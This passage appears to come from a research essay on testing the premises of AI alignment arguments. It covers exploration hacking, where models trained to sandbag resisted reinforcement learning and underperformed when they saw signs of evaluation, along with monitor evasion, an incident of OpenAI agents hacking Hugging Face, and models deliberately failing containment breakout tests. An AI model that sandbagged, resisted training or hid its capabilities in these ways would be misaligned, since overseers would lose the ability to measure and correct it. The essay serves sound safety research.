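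If a method removed the planted goal from 30 out of 30 models in a blind trial, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such models is below 10%. That bound would apply only to goals like those the red team chose. A goal that develops during months of ordinary training might be much harder to remove than one the red team added in a short extra round. A failure would be easier to interpret, since one surviving goal is enough to refute the claim that the method removes every misaligned goal.

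### Models that resist training

The premise that training finds the best strategies fails if models hack exploration. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, deliberately trained models to do this. Many reinforcement learning methods have a model attempt the same task several times and reinforce an attempt according to

(its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

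If every attempt is equally bad, none is above average, so the model has nothing to learn from. A model that tries a winning strategy once in a million attempts on average has less than a 10% chance of trying it at all in 100,000 attempts.

When Jang and colleagues only instructed Qwen3-14B to do badly on a programming benchmark, reinforcement learning restored its performance within 100 steps. When they first trained it to do badly, it stayed well below its real ability for more than 500 steps. On multiple-choice biology questions, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model that tried to pick wrong answers from 25% to over 50%, but didn't improve one that followed a fixed rule unrelated to the question's content. A version that followed the rule only 80% of the time also resisted the training.

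A more realistic version underperformed only when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. It passed about 20% of programming tests when it saw those signs and about 65% otherwise, and reinforcement learning hardly changed the 20% pass rate.

The researchers had some success in detecting these models. Another AI, reading only their final answers, could reliably tell them apart from smaller models that really were bad at the task. Adding a little random noise to the models' weights also exposed them, because noise usually makes a model worse, but here it briefly improved performance in the supposed evaluations by disrupting the habit of underperforming. Training on good examples from a smaller model recovered the hidden programming ability in about 80 to 100 steps, because learning from examples doesn't require exploration.

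The same team built the models and tested the detectors, so the trial wasn't blind. In their private reasoning, the models also wrote openly about underperforming, and Jang and colleagues call the success of their countermeasures "encouraging but expected". Current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing exploration too, if they have enough information about their training, but they mostly lack a tendency to act on such plans. They reason this way more often when they discover that information in their surroundings than when the developers state it in their instructions.

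The study refutes the assumption that reward stops rising only when a model has nothing left to learn, but it doesn't establish that the detectors will keep working. Establishing that would require red teams to plant subtler versions in larger models and other people to look for them.

The table matches premises of an argument about the limit with experiments that could count for or against them.

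| Premise | Experiment | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the final claims correctly in all but a fraction ε of cases. | Trained debaters argue about a subject with known answers, and people judge the claims that the debates end in. | The error rate stays below ε as the debaters get stronger. | Stronger debaters find claims that push the error rate above ε. |
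| Real questions have stable arguments. | An opponent changes a few sub-answers, choosing those that do the most damage. | The conclusion rarely changes. | A few changes often reverse it, and nobody can find a sturdier argument. |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win under the new rules. | Debaters train on questions where obfuscation wins under the old rules. | The honest side wins, including against stronger opponents. | The dishonest side still wins. |
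| Training finds the best strategies, or developers notice when it doesn't. | A red team plants exploration hacking, and others look for it blind. | They find nearly every case, and do no worse with larger models. | Planted cases pass every check. |
| AI help lets a judge keep up with stronger systems. | Sandwiching with several sizes of gap | The share of the gap closed stays level. | The share falls as the gap widens. |
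| The alignment method removes goals that its users don't know about. | A blind trial with planted goals | No planted goal survives, whatever the red team tries. | At least one survives. |

### Whether checkable tasks are too easy

All of these experiments need a known right answer for comparison. UK AISI points out that models may be unusually easy to align on tasks that people can easily oversee, so experiments on those tasks may systematically miss the ways a method fails.

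The debate experiments provide some evidence for this worry. Errors on the logic puzzles came mostly from accepting the proposer's framing of the problem, while errors on the programming problems came mostly from taking shortcuts. Since the typical error differed between two subjects with checkable answers, there is little reason to expect the errors in a subject without checkable answers to resemble those in either.

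One response is to pick harder tasks. UK AISI wants realistic test problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse, because general capability alone would be unlikely to produce progress on them. It also suggests hiding some of an AI's actions from the judge. The experimenters still have the full record, so they can measure how often the judge is wrong without access to it.

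These changes make the tests more demanding, but they reproduce only the difficulties that the experimenters thought of. Testing premises only reduces the problem, because a premise about stability or human error could also hold for medicine and fail for AI research. Experiments in many subjects would help, particularly if researchers predicted the results for a new subject before collecting them.

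### Wei Dai's worry about visible problems

Even a successful experiment could do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published in November 2025, Wei Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and argues as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. Solving the problem removes that obstacle and brings deployment forward.
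3. Illegible problems are no obstacle to deployment, because leaders don't notice them or don't understand them.
4. Therefore, work on highly legible problems leaves less time for the illegible ones, and its expected value may be low or even negative.

Dai concludes that the most important work is to make illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

Dai attributes to Christiano the counterargument that solving a legible problem may be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one. On this view, training current models on human feedback builds knowledge that researchers need for alignment methods that scale. Dai questions how strong that dependency is and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be better to work on.

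One commenter doubted the first step, because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought the harm was more direct, because people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse. A third observed that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to help others understand it.

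Events in 2026 give the first step some support. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's aim to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI did slow down in response to a problem its leaders could see, but only after a real attack and signs that the next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

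Dai's argument counts most against experiments that remove a visible misbehaviour without showing why it disappeared, since they can reassure leaders while the cause remains. It counts less against tests of premises. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted training, turning a hypothetical problem into one a company can reproduce and measure. This is close to what Dai asks for. Their work could still have the effect he fears if a company took success against these simple cases as proof that it had solved exploration hacking.

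### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI's proposal would apply them earlier, during training.

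According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to:

- avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their training tasks
- track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it
- attack their own test environments with versions of the model in training
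- keep records that nobody can alter
- monitor actions live, and automatically pause a run when an alert is serious

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, and not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

Much of this supports the local claim that if this model misbehaves during this run, it won't escape and somebody will notice. Developers could justify that claim by attacking the test environment and running blind trials of the monitors. They would have to make the case again for every run, so the proposal doesn't depend on one method that works at every level of capability.

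Showing that the model is aligned is harder, because the safety case has to cover the model that further training will produce, which doesn't exist yet. Developers could use a series of smaller runs to predict how often the larger model will misbehave, recognise tests or avoid exploring. They could publish these predictions before continuing, then pause partway through training to compare them with the model's actual behaviour. Repeated accurate predictions would be good evidence for the next step of similar size, but weaker evidence for a step that gave the model a new kind of opportunity, such as a real chance to seize control.

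OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases but can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company therefore depends heavily on containment during training, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. These tests are informative only if the models try as hard as they can. A model that deliberately failed to escape would make the containment look stronger than it was, so the case for containment also needs evidence that the models aren't hiding what they can do.
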